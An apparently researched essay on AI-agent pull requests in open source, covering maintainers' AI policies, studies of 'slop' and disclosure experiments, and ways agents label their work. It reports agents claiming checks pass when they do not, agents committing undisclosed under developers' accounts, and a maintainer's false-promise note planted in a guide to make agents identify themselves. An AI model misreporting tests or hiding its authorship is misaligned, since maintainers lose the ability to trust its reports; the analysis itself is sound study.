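The Loop project's *AI usage policy* lets maintainers question contributors whose replies "do not feel human" and close the pull request if they can't show that they understand it. Writing style is a poor basis for such suspicion. De Icaza's own post carries a note that he had an AI tool fix his English, so a maintainer judging by style might have doubted him too. An agent that wrote convincingly like a person would not arouse suspicion.

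De Icaza calls the contributors who cause the most trouble here "Promptsplainers". They ask a chatbot about a project and submit the confident explanation or sprawling patch it produces. When an experienced maintainer points out a flaw, they paste the comment into the chatbot and paste its answer back. De Icaza writes that even an occasional encounter can fill a maintainer with rage. The account belongs to a real person, who may be at the keyboard the whole time, but the maintainer is arguing with a program because that person relays messages without adding anything.

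Some contributors who use a language model deny it. Cro (2026), in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, describes contributors to the programming language Zig who said they had not used one, though the follow-up discussion made it obvious that they were relaying a model's mistakes.

Asking for an explanation is still the most common test. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* includes a question about suspected "drive-by" pull requests, which a newcomer seems to have generated with AI and may well abandon. Fifty-six percent of respondents would ask the contributor to demonstrate understanding before reviewing the code, and 38 percent would want the contributor to join a discussion of the problem first. Only 13 percent would close what looked like unmodified AI output, and 17 percent would do nothing special. Rahman and colleagues conclude that AI authorship alone was not grounds for rejection, though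 a few respondents did reject on that ground. Most described conditions that an AI-written change could meet.

A Promptsplainer can get around this test by pasting the question into the chatbot. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), a study of mentors in Google Summer of Code, which brings newcomers into open source, found that they had trouble verifying authorship and sometimes couldn't do it at all. It recommends asking contributors to explain and demonstrate their work. A live demonstration is harder to copy from a chatbot than a written answer, and it teaches an honest newcomer something even if the suspicion was wrong. But it takes time, which many of the volunteer mentors did not have.

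### Pull requests that maintainers marked as slop

The survey respondents describe a fairly patient process, but the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' November 2026 study of AI slop usually went through a shorter one. Maintainers often rename or label a bad pull request, so the researchers searched titles and labels for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". They found 1,959 matches and removed 173 false ones by hand. The remaining 1,786 came from only 76 of the 10,000 repositories, and two of those accounted for about 42 percent.

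Of these pull requests, 97.9 percent closed unmerged, mostly because a maintainer closed them, and half of those closures came within about six hours. The rejection rate is unsurprising, because a maintainer who writes "slop" on a pull request has usually decided to reject it already. Six hours isn't unusual either. Raskin and colleagues compare their sample with an older study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. Projects typically dealt with those in less than a day too, but merged about 85 percent of them.

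For 117 pull requests, the only reason maintainers gave was that they looked AI-made. Maintainers gave no reason in another 439 cases, though 339 of these came from the two largest contributors to the sample. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, but note that some projects may have a policy of not replying or may discuss such cases in private. When maintainers did explain, they mostly pointed to a specific problem. They cited a breach of the project's AI rules in 141 cases, changes that made no sense in 122 and duplicates of existing work in 76. They objected to AI in general in only nine cases.

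It is hard to know how many of the 117 were false accusations. Authors protested in 4.1 percent of all the cases, which Raskin and colleagues find mildly reassuring. But a beginner whose first contribution comes back with "slop" in the title may leave without protesting.

In 13.9 percent of the rejected pull requests, the author disclosed the use of AI at the outset, and in another 1.6 percent, the author did so after a maintainer asked. Because the sample leaves out the AI-written pull requests that maintainers accepted, these figures can't show whether disclosure helps or whether concealment causes rejection.

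As an invented example, suppose a project receives 1,000 AI-written pull requests and its maintainers mark 100 as slop, 14 of which carried a disclosure. Those counts don't show whether disclosure made a difference, because that depends on how many of the 1,000 disclosed. If 140 did, maintainers marked 10 percent of both the disclosed and undisclosed pull requests, so disclosure made no difference. If 400 did, they marked 3.5 percent of the disclosed ones and about 14 percent of the rest. If only 50 did, they marked 28 percent of the disclosed ones and about 9 percent of the rest.

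Even the missing total would not settle the question. Careful contributors may be more likely both to disclose and to test their work, which would make disclosure look more helpful than it is. Disclosure also makes it easier for a maintainer to call bad code *AI* slop, and AI-written code that nobody recognises never enters the sample. Separating these effects requires an experiment in which the same code appears with and without a disclosure.

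### "Judge the code, not the coder"

MJ Rathbun used this argument to attack a volunteer, but it has better advocates. A program runs the same way whoever wrote it. Someone whose charts crash on an empty spreadsheet wants the crash fixed and doesn't care who fixes it. A reviewer also learns more about the code by reading it than by knowing who wrote it. In the Saskatchewan survey, 17 percent of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort expressed roughly this view, although several people who argued for a single standard still expected a human to understand the result.

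The game engine Godot takes the other approach. De Icaza offered it a small bug fix, already tested in production, and disclosed how he had used AI. Godot rejected the fix under its rules. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements in its own copy of the engine and now has little reason to send them. He argues that policing where code came from punishes people who admit to using AI and encourages everyone else to keep quiet.

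Willison reports a similar case, in which the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, did not plan to offer Zig an improvement to its compiler because Zig bans AI-written code. This case is less persuasive because a Zig developer explained that the project would have refused the patch anyway for language-design reasons.

Others object that dishonest people will ignore any rule about disclosure. *AI Controversy in Open Source Project Contributions* (2026) predicts that bans in large projects will become "compliance theater", as contributors use AI, reword the text and say nothing. In *Documentation*, an email about proposed guidelines for the Linux kernel, Torvalds (2026) said that people who send slop obviously won't label it, but that the documentation is "for good actors". Labels can be worth having even if they inform maintainers only about honest contributors.

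Maintainers' first objection to "judge the code" is that judging takes the most work. A reviewer has to open a 10,000-line change to find out that it is worthless, and Zig has received changes that long from first-time contributors. Knowing something about the author helps a maintainer decide which changes to open.

Cro also explains why even correct code may not be enough. Helping a newcomer finish a pull request often takes a maintainer longer than writing the change would. Zig's maintainers help anyway, because most of a contributor's value comes later, once they know the code and the team trusts them to fix what they broke. Cro compares this to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". On this view, it hardly matters that nobody can detect AI reliably, because the ban is meant to direct the team's limited attention towards people who are likely to become trusted contributors.

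This argument works well for a project like Zig, which has more willing newcomers than it can teach. Cro concedes that a worthwhile contributor could use a language model, but sees no point in taking the risk when Zig has so many other candidates. The sole maintainer of a library with no queue of newcomers can't be as selective. The argument is also weaker for a finished fix that needs no teaching, and weaker still for someone like de Icaza, who would be a good bet by every measure except the one Godot applied. When an agent acts alone, the operator is the only person to bet on, so a project that follows Zig's reasoning would need to know who the operator is.

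In July 2026, developers of GHC, the main compiler for the language Haskell, argued over a draft policy that combined disclosure labels with a strong preference for human-written code. Angermann (2026) did not object to labelling by itself, but thought the stated preference turned the label into a "judgmental declaration". Julian Ospald replied that labels give reviewers context and are part of respectful collaboration. Ospald is right that reviewers gain context from labels, but Angermann's objection is about whether they will get it, because a contributor who expects the label to count against the code has a reason to leave it off.

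## Does disclosing AI authorship make a merge less likely?

A contributor who doesn't disclose AI authorship is guessing that disclosure would make a merge less likely. Raskin and colleagues' slop study can't test that guess, but an experiment can. In *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on “Good First Issues” in Open-Source Projects*, Sabău (2026) describes sending pull requests with and without AI disclosure to real projects for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

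### Ninety pull requests to 45 projects

Between January and March 2026, Sabău sent two pull requests to each of 45 GitHub projects written in Python, TypeScript or Java. Each pull request addressed a "good first issue", the kind of beginner's task that Shambaugh had set aside at matplotlib. Sabău chose these tasks partly because maintainers tend to be lenient with the newcomers who take them on.

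GitHub Copilot, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, did most of the work. Sabău gave it the issue text and a list of tests its change had to pass. Sabău then read the result, held back anything the model seemed to have made up, and submitted the rest from a personal account. When a maintainer commented, Sabău passed the comment to Copilot, which revised the code.

Thirty pull requests to ordinary projects included a bold line in the description, "The code in this pull request was generated by GitHub Copilot", followed by the name of the model. Another thirty to ordinary projects omitted the line. The other thirty included it and went to projects that Sabău calls "agent-friendly" because they contain instruction files for AI coding tools. Copilot drafted all 90 descriptions from the same instructions, so the two groups sent to ordinary projects differed in disclosure but not in voice.

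| Outcome | Ordinary projects, disclosed | Ordinary projects, undisclosed | Agent-friendly projects, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 18 | 17 | 10 |
| No activity for 30 days | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Closed under a rule or preference against AI-generated code | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Closed for too little human review or testing of AI code | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Closed because the contributor did not respond | 0 | 2 | 1 |
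| Closed for other reasons | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Sabău counted a pull request as rejected once it had gone 30 days without activity. (The thesis's own breakdown lists eight inactive undisclosed pull requests, but only seven fit its totals.)

### How much a three-point gap can show

Maintainers of ordinary projects merged 60 percent of the disclosed pull requests and 56.7 percent of the undisclosed ones. Sabău's test of this difference gave p = 0.793, which means that if the label had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 79 percent of the time. Sabău concludes in the thesis that disclosure made "no meaningful difference" to acceptance.

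That is too strong a conclusion for groups of 30. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a difference like this one, is

√(0.600 × 0.400 / 30 + 0.567 × 0.433 / 30) ≈ 0.127,

or 12.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3.3-point gap gives a 95 percent interval from about minus 22 to plus 28 points. So the results are compatible with a label that costs a contributor 20 merges in every 100 pull requests, and also with one that gains them 25. A study would need nearly 400 pull requests in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop of ten points.

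Even this interval is probably too narrow. The calculation treats the 30 pull requests in a group as independent, but each project received two, and the same maintainers may have judged both. If both always had the same outcome, each group would contain only 15 independent results, and the interval would run from about minus 32 to plus 39.

Sabău also sent all 90 pull requests from one account. A maintainer who received an undisclosed one could click on the account's name and find disclosed ones in other projects, in which case leaving out the disclosure line hid very little. This would make the study understate any effect of disclosure.

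Merges were rarest in the projects that had prepared for AI agents. Every pull request in that group carried the label, so we can't tell from this result what effect the label had. Most of the unmerged ones went unanswered. These projects had also received far more pull requests since May 2025, about 1,500 each on average against roughly 500 in the ordinary groups, so a long queue could explain much of the lack of response. Sabău treats the groups as comparable because the differences in size weren't statistically significant, but with 15 projects in each group, a test can easily miss a large difference.

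### The reasons maintainers gave

Disclosure seems to have changed the reasons for rejection more than the number of rejections. Maintainers of ordinary projects closed six pull requests in each group. Four of the six closures in the disclosed group had to do with AI. Two came under an explicit policy against mainly AI-generated contributions. In the other two, one maintainer preferred a competing pull request that wasn't fully AI-generated, and another wanted evidence that somebody had tested the change locally.

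The label may have prevented those four merges, with luck elsewhere making up the difference, or maintainers might have closed some of the four anyway and cited the label because it was an easy reason to give. Six closures are too few to tell. The label very likely did cause the two policy closures. Those projects had said they didn't want such code, and the disclosure let them act on that, so it's odd to call the closures a penalty for honesty. If Sabău had left out the line, the projects might have merged code they had asked people not to send.

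Some maintainers raised the use of AI even when the pull request didn't disclose it. Among pull requests in ordinary projects that received human feedback, 6 of the 27 disclosed ones and 2 of the 22 undisclosed ones drew comments expressing distrust of AI-generated work. Maintainers also closed two undisclosed pull requests under a rule against using AI for good first issues, though they adopted the rule after Sabău had submitted the code. They evidently believed the work was AI-assisted.

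A different maintainer asked a series of questions about design decisions and how certain parameters behaved in two related undisclosed pull requests. Each time, the contributor sent new code and no written answer. The maintainer eventually closed both pull requests, explaining that code alone was not helpful and that the questions were still open.

Sabău's procedure had caused this, because it passed comments to Copilot as instructions for revising code and gave it no way to reply in words. The maintainer couldn't know that, and saw what looked like a newcomer who kept ignoring direct questions. A disclosure might have explained the silence, though it wouldn't have answered the questions. A couple of factual sentences about the parameters might have got both pull requests merged. The undisclosed group would then have led by 19 to 18, so the disclosed group's original lead of one is weak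 evidence that disclosure helps.

### Sending undisclosed AI work to volunteers

Sabău defends the undisclosed group on several grounds. The pull requests were genuine attempts to fix real issues, and none touched security or made breaking changes. Not all projects require disclosure, and maintainers routinely review code from strangers. The account also belonged to a real person, so there was no false identity. These points make the experiment milder than the Luc Esape case, where the researchers invented a colleague.

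The study still took up the time of maintainers who hadn't agreed to join it. People left 135 comments and 100 reviews on the undisclosed pull requests, one of which drew 42 comments. Reviewers usually give that much feedback on a good first issue to help a beginner learn, but here a student passed it to Copilot. The experiment also used up, or at least temporarily tied up, 90 tasks that projects had reserved for people learning to contribute.

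These tasks were attractive for research partly because maintainers are lenient towards newcomers, and maintainers who didn't know about the AI may have been lenient because of a false belief. Repairnator's developers at least told people afterwards that Luc was a bot. Sabău's discussion of ethics doesn't mention telling the maintainers anything.

The best argument for the experiment is that researchers can't measure the effect of not knowing about AI authorship if they disclose it to everyone. Maintainers and contributors would both benefit from a reliable answer. But a study with 30 pull requests in each group was unlikely to provide one, and it's harder to justify taking volunteers' time without their consent when the result leaves the question open. A small study of only disclosed pull requests would have raised fewer objections, since maintainers could have chosen to ignore them.

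### An AI label at Microsoft

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested an AI label on 447 software engineers at Microsoft, who knew they were in a study. In autumn 2025, each engineer reviewed four short code changes, three of which contained planted bugs. The changes came from four fictional colleagues, two junior engineers and two "principal" engineers, a senior rank.

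Commit messages from one junior and one senior author ended with a sentence stating that AI had assisted with the code. For the other two authors, the sentence stated that no AI had been used. The software shuffled code, authors and sentences for each participant, so any difference in ratings between the two sentences had to come from the sentences themselves or from chance.

Engineers rated authors who had used AI almost exactly as competent as those who had not. The difference was d = -0.07, where d is the gap between the two average ratings divided by their standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The sample was large enough to give a narrow interval, from -0.130 to +0.061 on the study's own scale, where one unit is about one standard deviation. This makes it much better evidence of a small effect than the Delft result.

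Participants rated the same code lower for quality, readability and security when it was labelled as a junior engineer's work, and they thought the junior authors less skilful. So labels could influence these engineers, even though the AI label had no detectable effect.

Another possible explanation is that many participants didn't notice the AI disclosure. It was one sentence in the commit message, while the author's title stayed in view beside a picture at the top of the page. Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had seen the disclosure. At least some had read it, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

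The experiment also differs from a real pull request in two relevant ways. On GitHub, contributors who don't disclose AI use usually say nothing about it, rather than stating that they used none. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject anything. The closest they came to a decision was saying whether they would recommend the author for a job, and neither label changed that. Rank affected engineers' opinions of an author but not their hiring recommendations, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal.

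Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. That is no reason to reject the result, but it would be good to see it repeated at a company with a smaller financial stake in the answer.

### Experiments that found a penalty

Butler and colleagues set out to test three earlier findings, and the one closest to their study in design came from a large Chinese technology company. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code, telling some that another engineer had written it with AI and others that the engineer had written it without AI. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the drop was larger for women and older workers.

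The researchers had been trying to explain why so few engineers used the company's AI assistant. The company had installed it on every work device and promoted it heavily, yet adoption among 28,698 engineers was low and uneven (Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*). If engineers expect colleagues to think less of them for using the tool, some will avoid it. Others may use it without saying so, as one would expect from Angermann's objection to the GHC labels.

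*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments covering work well beyond software. Across them, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who didn't. The tasks ranged from analysis to creative work, and the people judged included professors, analysts and supervisors. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports over 5,000 participants and drops in trust of 16 to 20 percent. According to Butler and colleagues, the penalty persisted even when the person had used AI only for proofreading.

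Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), found that disclosure lowered trust by making people seem less typical, less committed and less authentic. Maintainers similarly worry about commitment when they can't tell whether a contributor will still be around after the merge.

But the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use later. A contributor deciding whether to disclose should therefore compare the loss of trust from disclosing with the larger loss from being exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure. That chance may be low for someone sending a single typo fix, but someone who hopes to contribute for years has many more opportunities to be found out, and more to lose.

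### When the label names a machine

In those studies the label described a person who had used AI. *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) tested a label that presented a machine as the sole author. The researchers showed 60 real pull requests to 37 computer science students at the University of Michigan while scanning their brains. Each pull request came with a photograph of a man, a photograph of a woman, or a computer avatar that stood for an automated repair tool. Students had 25 seconds to read each change and accept or reject it. The researchers then swapped the labels for a second set of students, so that every change appeared under two different labels.

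In a study by Huang and colleagues, students accepted 78.0 percent of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7 percent of those labelled as a man's and 84.4 percent of those labelled as a woman's. The reported 4 percent lower acceptance of machine code is right if it compares machines with men and women together. The gap between the machine and man labels is under two points and could easily be chance. Its 95 percent interval runs from about minus 6 to plus 3 points, treating the roughly 574 decisions for each label as independent. Most of the statistically significant difference in the study comes from the higher rate for changes labelled as a woman's.

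The students' opinions were much harsher than their decisions. In a questionnaire afterwards, students made 23 comments that the changes attributed to the machine were worse and 8 that they were better. Some called them confusing or hard to read, even though people had written all the changes. Yet only four students said they would consider whether a person or a machine had produced a pull request.

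Huang and colleagues misled the students about the experiment's purpose and explained it to them afterwards, as the university's research rules required. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), a related eye-tracking experiment, also found that people reviewed code differently depending on its stated origin. Participants didn't always favor people over machines, though. They were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool.

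An older experiment more closely resembles the case of an agent that talks to people. In *Among the Machines*, Murgia and colleagues (2016) built a bot that answered questions about error messages from git, the program that most developers use to track changes. They ran it on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where it posed first as an ordinary user and then openly identified itself as a bot. The two versions worked identically but drew "quite different reactions". Repairnator's developers cited this study when they disguised their bot as Luc Esape.

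The evidence in favor of disguising Luc is rather thin. Murgia and colleagues ran the two versions one after the other, so the questions and the readers may have differed between runs. Also, a Stack Overflow reader who distrusts an answer can just try another one, whereas a maintainer who merges a change may have to look after it for years.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from who did the judging and what the label told them.

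| Experiment | Who judged | What the label described | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabău | Open-source maintainers | A person's pull request with Copilot's code | None detected on merges, with a very wide interval |
| Butler and colleagues | Microsoft engineers, nearly all AI users | A person assisted by AI | None detected on perceived competence |
| Acar and colleagues | Engineers at a company with low AI adoption | A person assisted by AI | Competence rated 9 percent lower |
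| Schilke and Reimann | People judging many kinds of work | Mostly a person who had used AI | Lower trust |
| Huang and colleagues | Students in 2020 | A machine acting alone | Slightly fewer changes accepted |
| Murgia and colleagues | Stack Overflow users | A machine acting alone | Different reactions to identical behaviour |

The reviewers' own use of AI can explain most of the gap between the two company experiments. Butler and colleagues point out that in the Chinese study, the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI (d = -0.46), while adopters penalized authors very little (d = -0.02). Only 41 percent of that company's engineers had adopted the assistant, while 97.8 percent of the Microsoft participants used AI to write code at least occasionally.

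If the Chinese figures also held at Microsoft, the average penalty would be 0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46, or about 0.03, counting everyone who ever uses AI as an adopter. Counting the 18.1 percent who use it only occasionally as non-adopters raises this to about 0.11. Butler and colleagues measured 0.07, which falls between the two estimates, so the two experiments may have found the same effect in different workforces.

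The penalty may not disappear as more people use AI. Those who already use it chose to, and they may have had a higher opinion of AI-assisted work from the start. Someone whose employer makes them use an agent might stay just as doubtful. Schilke and Reimann also found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology. Open-source maintainers are divided too, as the EuroPython group was. The same label could therefore greatly reduce a contributor's chance of a merge in one project and have no effect in another, which an average like Sabău's wouldn't show.

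The label's wording may also matter, though the direction of the effect is less clear. Schilke and Reimann hypothesize that people will trust a person who discloses AI use less than an autonomous AI agent doing the same task, a point Glessmer (2025) highlights in notes on their paper. They reason that mixing human and machine work makes it unclear who was in charge. If they are right, reviewers could trust "an AI agent wrote this" more than "I wrote this with AI".

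Butler and colleagues write that their data don't reproduce this pattern. But none of their labels described a machine acting alone, so the study could show only that AI assistance did no detectable harm compared with no AI. Huang and colleagues had a label for a machine but none for a person using an AI tool. Maintainers also have a practical reason to prefer a person using AI to a machine acting alone, because the person can explain the change.

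In these experiments, any lower rating of identical code counts as bias. That's a fair description of the ratings, but a reviewer who looks at a change for 25 seconds can't check everything in it and has to rely partly on what they know about its source. If AI-written changes have often gone wrong in a project, its maintainer has good reason to check the next one more carefully. Some sound changes will wait longer, but to the maintainer the extra scrutiny may be worth the delay.

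### Agents acting alone

The Microsoft experiment is the most precise evidence on disclosure by a person who writes code with an assistant and stays to answer questions, at least where reviewers use AI themselves. It is weak evidence about Dana Reyes's agent, which works by itself. The Chinese experiment and most of what Schilke and Reimann tested are also weak evidence about the agent, because the labels described a person's work.

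Huang and Murgia tested the right sort of label, but on bots that predate modern language models. A student in 2020 who saw a computer avatar had reason to expect a clumsy patch from a repair tool. Maintainers in 2026 have often reviewed dozens of agents' pull requests, and may expect fluent, plausible code that still needs careful checking. That change in expectations could make the penalty for disclosure larger or smaller.

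Sabău's experiment is the closest to this situation, since an agent wrote the code and real maintainers decided whether to merge it. But the pull requests came from the account of a person who had approved each one, so a maintainer who read the disclosure could still assume they were dealing with a person. None of these experiments compares labelled and unlabelled pull requests from an agent with its own bot account, where maintainers couldn't assume that.

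A better experiment would need several hundred pull requests in each group and the maintainers' consent. Projects could agree in advance to receive some unlabelled AI pull requests over the following year, and the researchers could identify them at the end. The projects that volunteered would probably be friendlier to AI than most, and their maintainers might become more suspicious of all contributors. Even so, the results would be more useful than those from another 30 pull requests sent to maintainers who never agreed to take part.

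For now, Dana Reyes can expect projects that ban AI-written code and enforce the ban to reject her agent's pull requests because of the label. In other projects, the label could have almost no effect, but the available experiments are too small or too different from her case to provide an estimate.

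## How can an agent disclose itself, and do agents do it?

If Dana Reyes accepts that uncertainty and wants her agent to disclose itself, she still has to choose where. A pull request has at least six places for a disclosure, and the last column of this table shows which ones a maintainer sees when reading a late reply by email.

| Method | Who sees it | How it gets lost | Reaches an emailed reply? |
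|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Anyone who sees the account's name beside a comment or change | The agent runs under a developer's own account | Yes, as the sender |
| Marker in the title | Anyone looking through the list of pull requests | Someone renames the pull request | Yes, in the subject line |
| Statement in the description | Reviewers who open the pull request and start at the top | Later readers skip it, or a rewrite drops it | No |
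| Template checkbox | The same reviewers | The contributor deletes the template or leaves the box empty | No |
| Commit trailer | Anyone who reads the full commit message, even years later | A user or project turns it off, or the merge drops it | No |
| Line in every reply | Anyone who reads that reply | The agent leaves it out | Yes |

A bot account discloses the agent even if the model writes nothing about itself. But many agents act under a developer's name, as Farrag found with Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, often without anyone having decided to hide them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that used agents to write a computer-checked proof. The first agents used the login details stored on their users' machines and committed without trailers. The team set up bot accounts and trailers only later, and 788 of the 2,778 commits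 (28.4 percent) are explicitly marked as an agent's.

A trailer can last longest because it stays in the project's history, but it also has the most ways to disappear. Many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one with a new message, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that trailers may not survive this. Users can also replace Claude Code's trailer with any text or turn Cursor's off, as Horikawa, Li and colleagues report in *Agent or Human?* (2026). In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases.

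Some projects tell agents to leave the trailer out. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) searched 22,854 popular repositories for instruction files written for agents and found them in 26.3 percent. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4 percent prohibit naming an AI and 3.5 percent require it. For pull request descriptions, requiring disclosure is more common than prohibiting it, at 5.7 percent and 1.9 percent.

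In *doc: Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors*, a proposal to the Bitcoin Core project, sedited (2026) objects to calling an agent a "co-author", arguing that a co-author should be somebody who can fully understand the commit. This objection concerns credit and responsibility, and a differently worded commit trailer would answer it.

Projects' own AI policies mostly place disclosure in the pull request description. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, counted 105 disclosure locations specified in such policies. Sixty-eight were pull request descriptions, 28 were commit messages and two were comments. A contributor could therefore follow most of these policies without labelling any replies.

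### The third reply, read by email

Suppose Dana's agent opens a pull request for the charting fix from her account, and the description begins "An AI agent wrote this change for Dana Reyes." The agent answers two questions from a maintainer. Three days later, the maintainer brings in a colleague who looks after the program's menus, and the agent replies a third time. The colleague reads this reply in an email on a phone: "Good point. I moved the warning to the status bar, because a pop-up would interrupt people who open several files."

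The email comes from Dana Reyes, has the subject line "Handle empty spreadsheets", and doesn't mention AI. The colleague replies with three paragraphs on how the menus came to be the way they are, hoping that Dana will take on the next menu bug. Dana's disclosure was true and public, but the colleague hadn't seen it when deciding whether to spend half an hour teaching.

A separate bot account would have changed the sender's name, and a title beginning "[AI agent]" would have changed the subject line. Opening the reply with "AI agent for Dana Reyes:" would also have worked, and would have added only five words. Regular readers of the thread will soon stop noticing those words, which does no harm once they know an agent is posting. The label is most useful when a person and an agent share an account, because readers have no other way to know which of them wrote a given reply. Dana would do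 better to have the surrounding software add the label to each comment the agent posts than to rely on the model to include it.

### What "AI-assisted" leaves out

Some projects want to know how much of the work the AI did. picoclaw, whose policy Hora and Robbes quote in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), has three levels:

| picoclaw's level | What the AI did | What the contributor did |
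|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | Wrote the code | Reviewed and validated it |
| Mostly AI-generated | Produced the draft | Made significant modifications |
| Mostly human-written | Gave suggestions, or nothing at all | Led the work |

These levels are much more useful than a yes or no, but they leave two gaps. The lowest level doesn't distinguish contributors who took suggestions from an AI from those who didn't use one. The highest, "fully AI-generated", still requires that a person reviewed the change, so there is no level for a change that an agent wrote and submitted without human review. picoclaw may intend this, since its policy makes contributors responsible for what they submit. kornia, an image-processing library, separates "human-written" from "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated", and promises not to punish anyone who misjudges which of the last two applies.

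The usual phrase, "AI-assisted", is wrong for a change that no person has read. It implies that the AI helped a person, so a maintainer will picture a developer who understood the problem, used a tool for part of the work and can answer questions about the result. Many respondents to the Saskatchewan survey relied on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, but if that person hasn't read the change, the change has benefited very little from their expertise.

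The common "Assisted-by" trailer has the same fault when an agent works alone. Apache Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, also accepts "Generated-by", which would be accurate in that case.

An agent can disclose both how much the AI wrote and how much a person checked, and the second is usually more useful to a reviewer. Wagtail, a system for building websites, has its agents report both. *Open source maintenance, new contributors, and AI agents* (Colas, 2025) shows an example, a notice that the pull request includes AI-assisted code, followed by "The code has not yet been reviewed by a human." The term "AI-assisted" is vague and could suggest that a person had already checked the code, but the second sentence corrects that impression.

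### A model disclosure

For the charting fix, the description could begin like this:

> An AI agent (Claude Code) wrote this change and this description, running unattended for Dana Reyes (@dana-reyes). It ran the full test suite (214 passed) and opened an empty file without a crash. Dana has read this description but not the code.

This disclosure gives the name of the system, the operator, what the agent tested and what a person checked, in about 40 words. The policies that Hora and colleagues studied mostly require less. Of 122 requirements on content, 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the agent's name, 16 for the extent of use and nine for the model version. The Linux kernel has stopped requiring model names to avoid giving software companies free advertising, and reviewers lose little without them.

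PKP, which makes publishing software, offers a sample disclosure for people who use AI. In it, the contributor explains that they used a model "because my SQL skills are rusty" (SQL is a language for querying databases). A reviewer who reads that knows which part of the change to check most carefully.

A maintainer should trust the sentence about tests least. The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools that AI models can connect to, has encountered agents that claim checks are passing when they aren't. A link to the test run would let the reviewer confirm the result. The last sentence needs updating if Dana reads the code. She may well want to read it before publishing, since it's uncomfortable to put "but not the code" under her own name.

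### A false promise and an open request

In March 2026 the same maintainer, who writes as punkpeye, tried to get agents to identify themselves. The list was receiving 20, 50 or more pull requests a day, many of them apparently from agents whose operators wanted their own projects listed. According to Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem*, punkpeye added a note to the contribution guide offering automated agents a "streamlined process" in which pull requests with three robot emoji at the end of the title would be merged faster.

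In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the robot emoji, and punkpeye guessed that another eight were also automated. If that guess is right, 29 of the 40 came from agents, and 72 percent of those disclosed it when asked, though agents had not been doing so before. Some of the 21 may also have come from people who added the emoji to get ahead in the queue.

There was no faster process. punkpeye dealt first with the pull requests that lacked the emoji, so the agents that complied were handled last. The trick worked because the agents couldn't check the offer, and they can't check a sincere one either. Terraform, a tool for managing computing infrastructure, asks agents to mark their pull request titles "for expedited processing", but an operator who has read about punkpeye's trick has a reason to tell the agent to ignore that request.

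Godot's developers considered the same trick a month later and argued about whether to use its false promise. StarryWorm (2026), in *Add self-disclosure for AI bots*, reported that agents had by then identified themselves in more than 400 pull requests to punkpeye's list, and proposed a note for Godot's own guide. One maintainer asked for evidence that a deceptive trap worked better than a plain request, but nobody had any. Another participant worried that newcomers would read the false promise without knowing who it was for. On 21 April the project merged an honest request for agents to disclose themselves, in a comment that is hidden on the formatted page but visible in the raw text that an agent reads.

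Agents had little incentive to comply with the note, because Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* already prohibited contributions made entirely by AI, and disclosure meant admitting a breach. Later in the year, Godot (2026) announced a stricter policy, which confirmed that using an autonomous agent leads to an automatic ban. Neither that announcement nor the discussion of the note reports how many agents disclosed themselves.

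The two cases differ in incentives as well as honesty, so they don't show whether lying works better than asking honestly. The list promised agents a benefit, while Godot's rules promised rejection. A fair comparison would test the honest request in projects that accept work from agents.

### Where agents look for instructions

Both notes work only if an agent reads the contribution guide, and many agents don't. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, describes trying better guidelines, better documentation and a wiki. None of it helped, because agents read what is in front of them and don't look for more.

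The agents that sent projects to punkpeye's list evidently did read its guide, possibly because an agent told to get a project onto a list needs to find out how the list works. Ivorforce, a Godot maintainer, noted that OpenClaw agents sometimes explore a contribution guide by themselves, while people who work through Claude Code or Copilot are harder to reach through one.

AutoGPT had more success with instruction files that coding tools load automatically. It began with CLAUDE.md, found that Copilot and Codex ignored it, and moved the contents to AGENTS.md, which several tools read. Wagtail's disclosure notice comes from an instruction in its own AGENTS.md. Colas writes that the instruction seems to work well across a wide range of popular agents, but gives no numbers.

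AutoGPT also warned agents that it would close any pull request that didn't follow its template. The agents complied even before the project turned on automatic closing. Human contributors sometimes strayed from the template, but Tindle treats that as a sign of a person and is kinder to them. A template field for disclosure, backed by a believable threat, might get more agents to disclose than a paragraph in a guide would.

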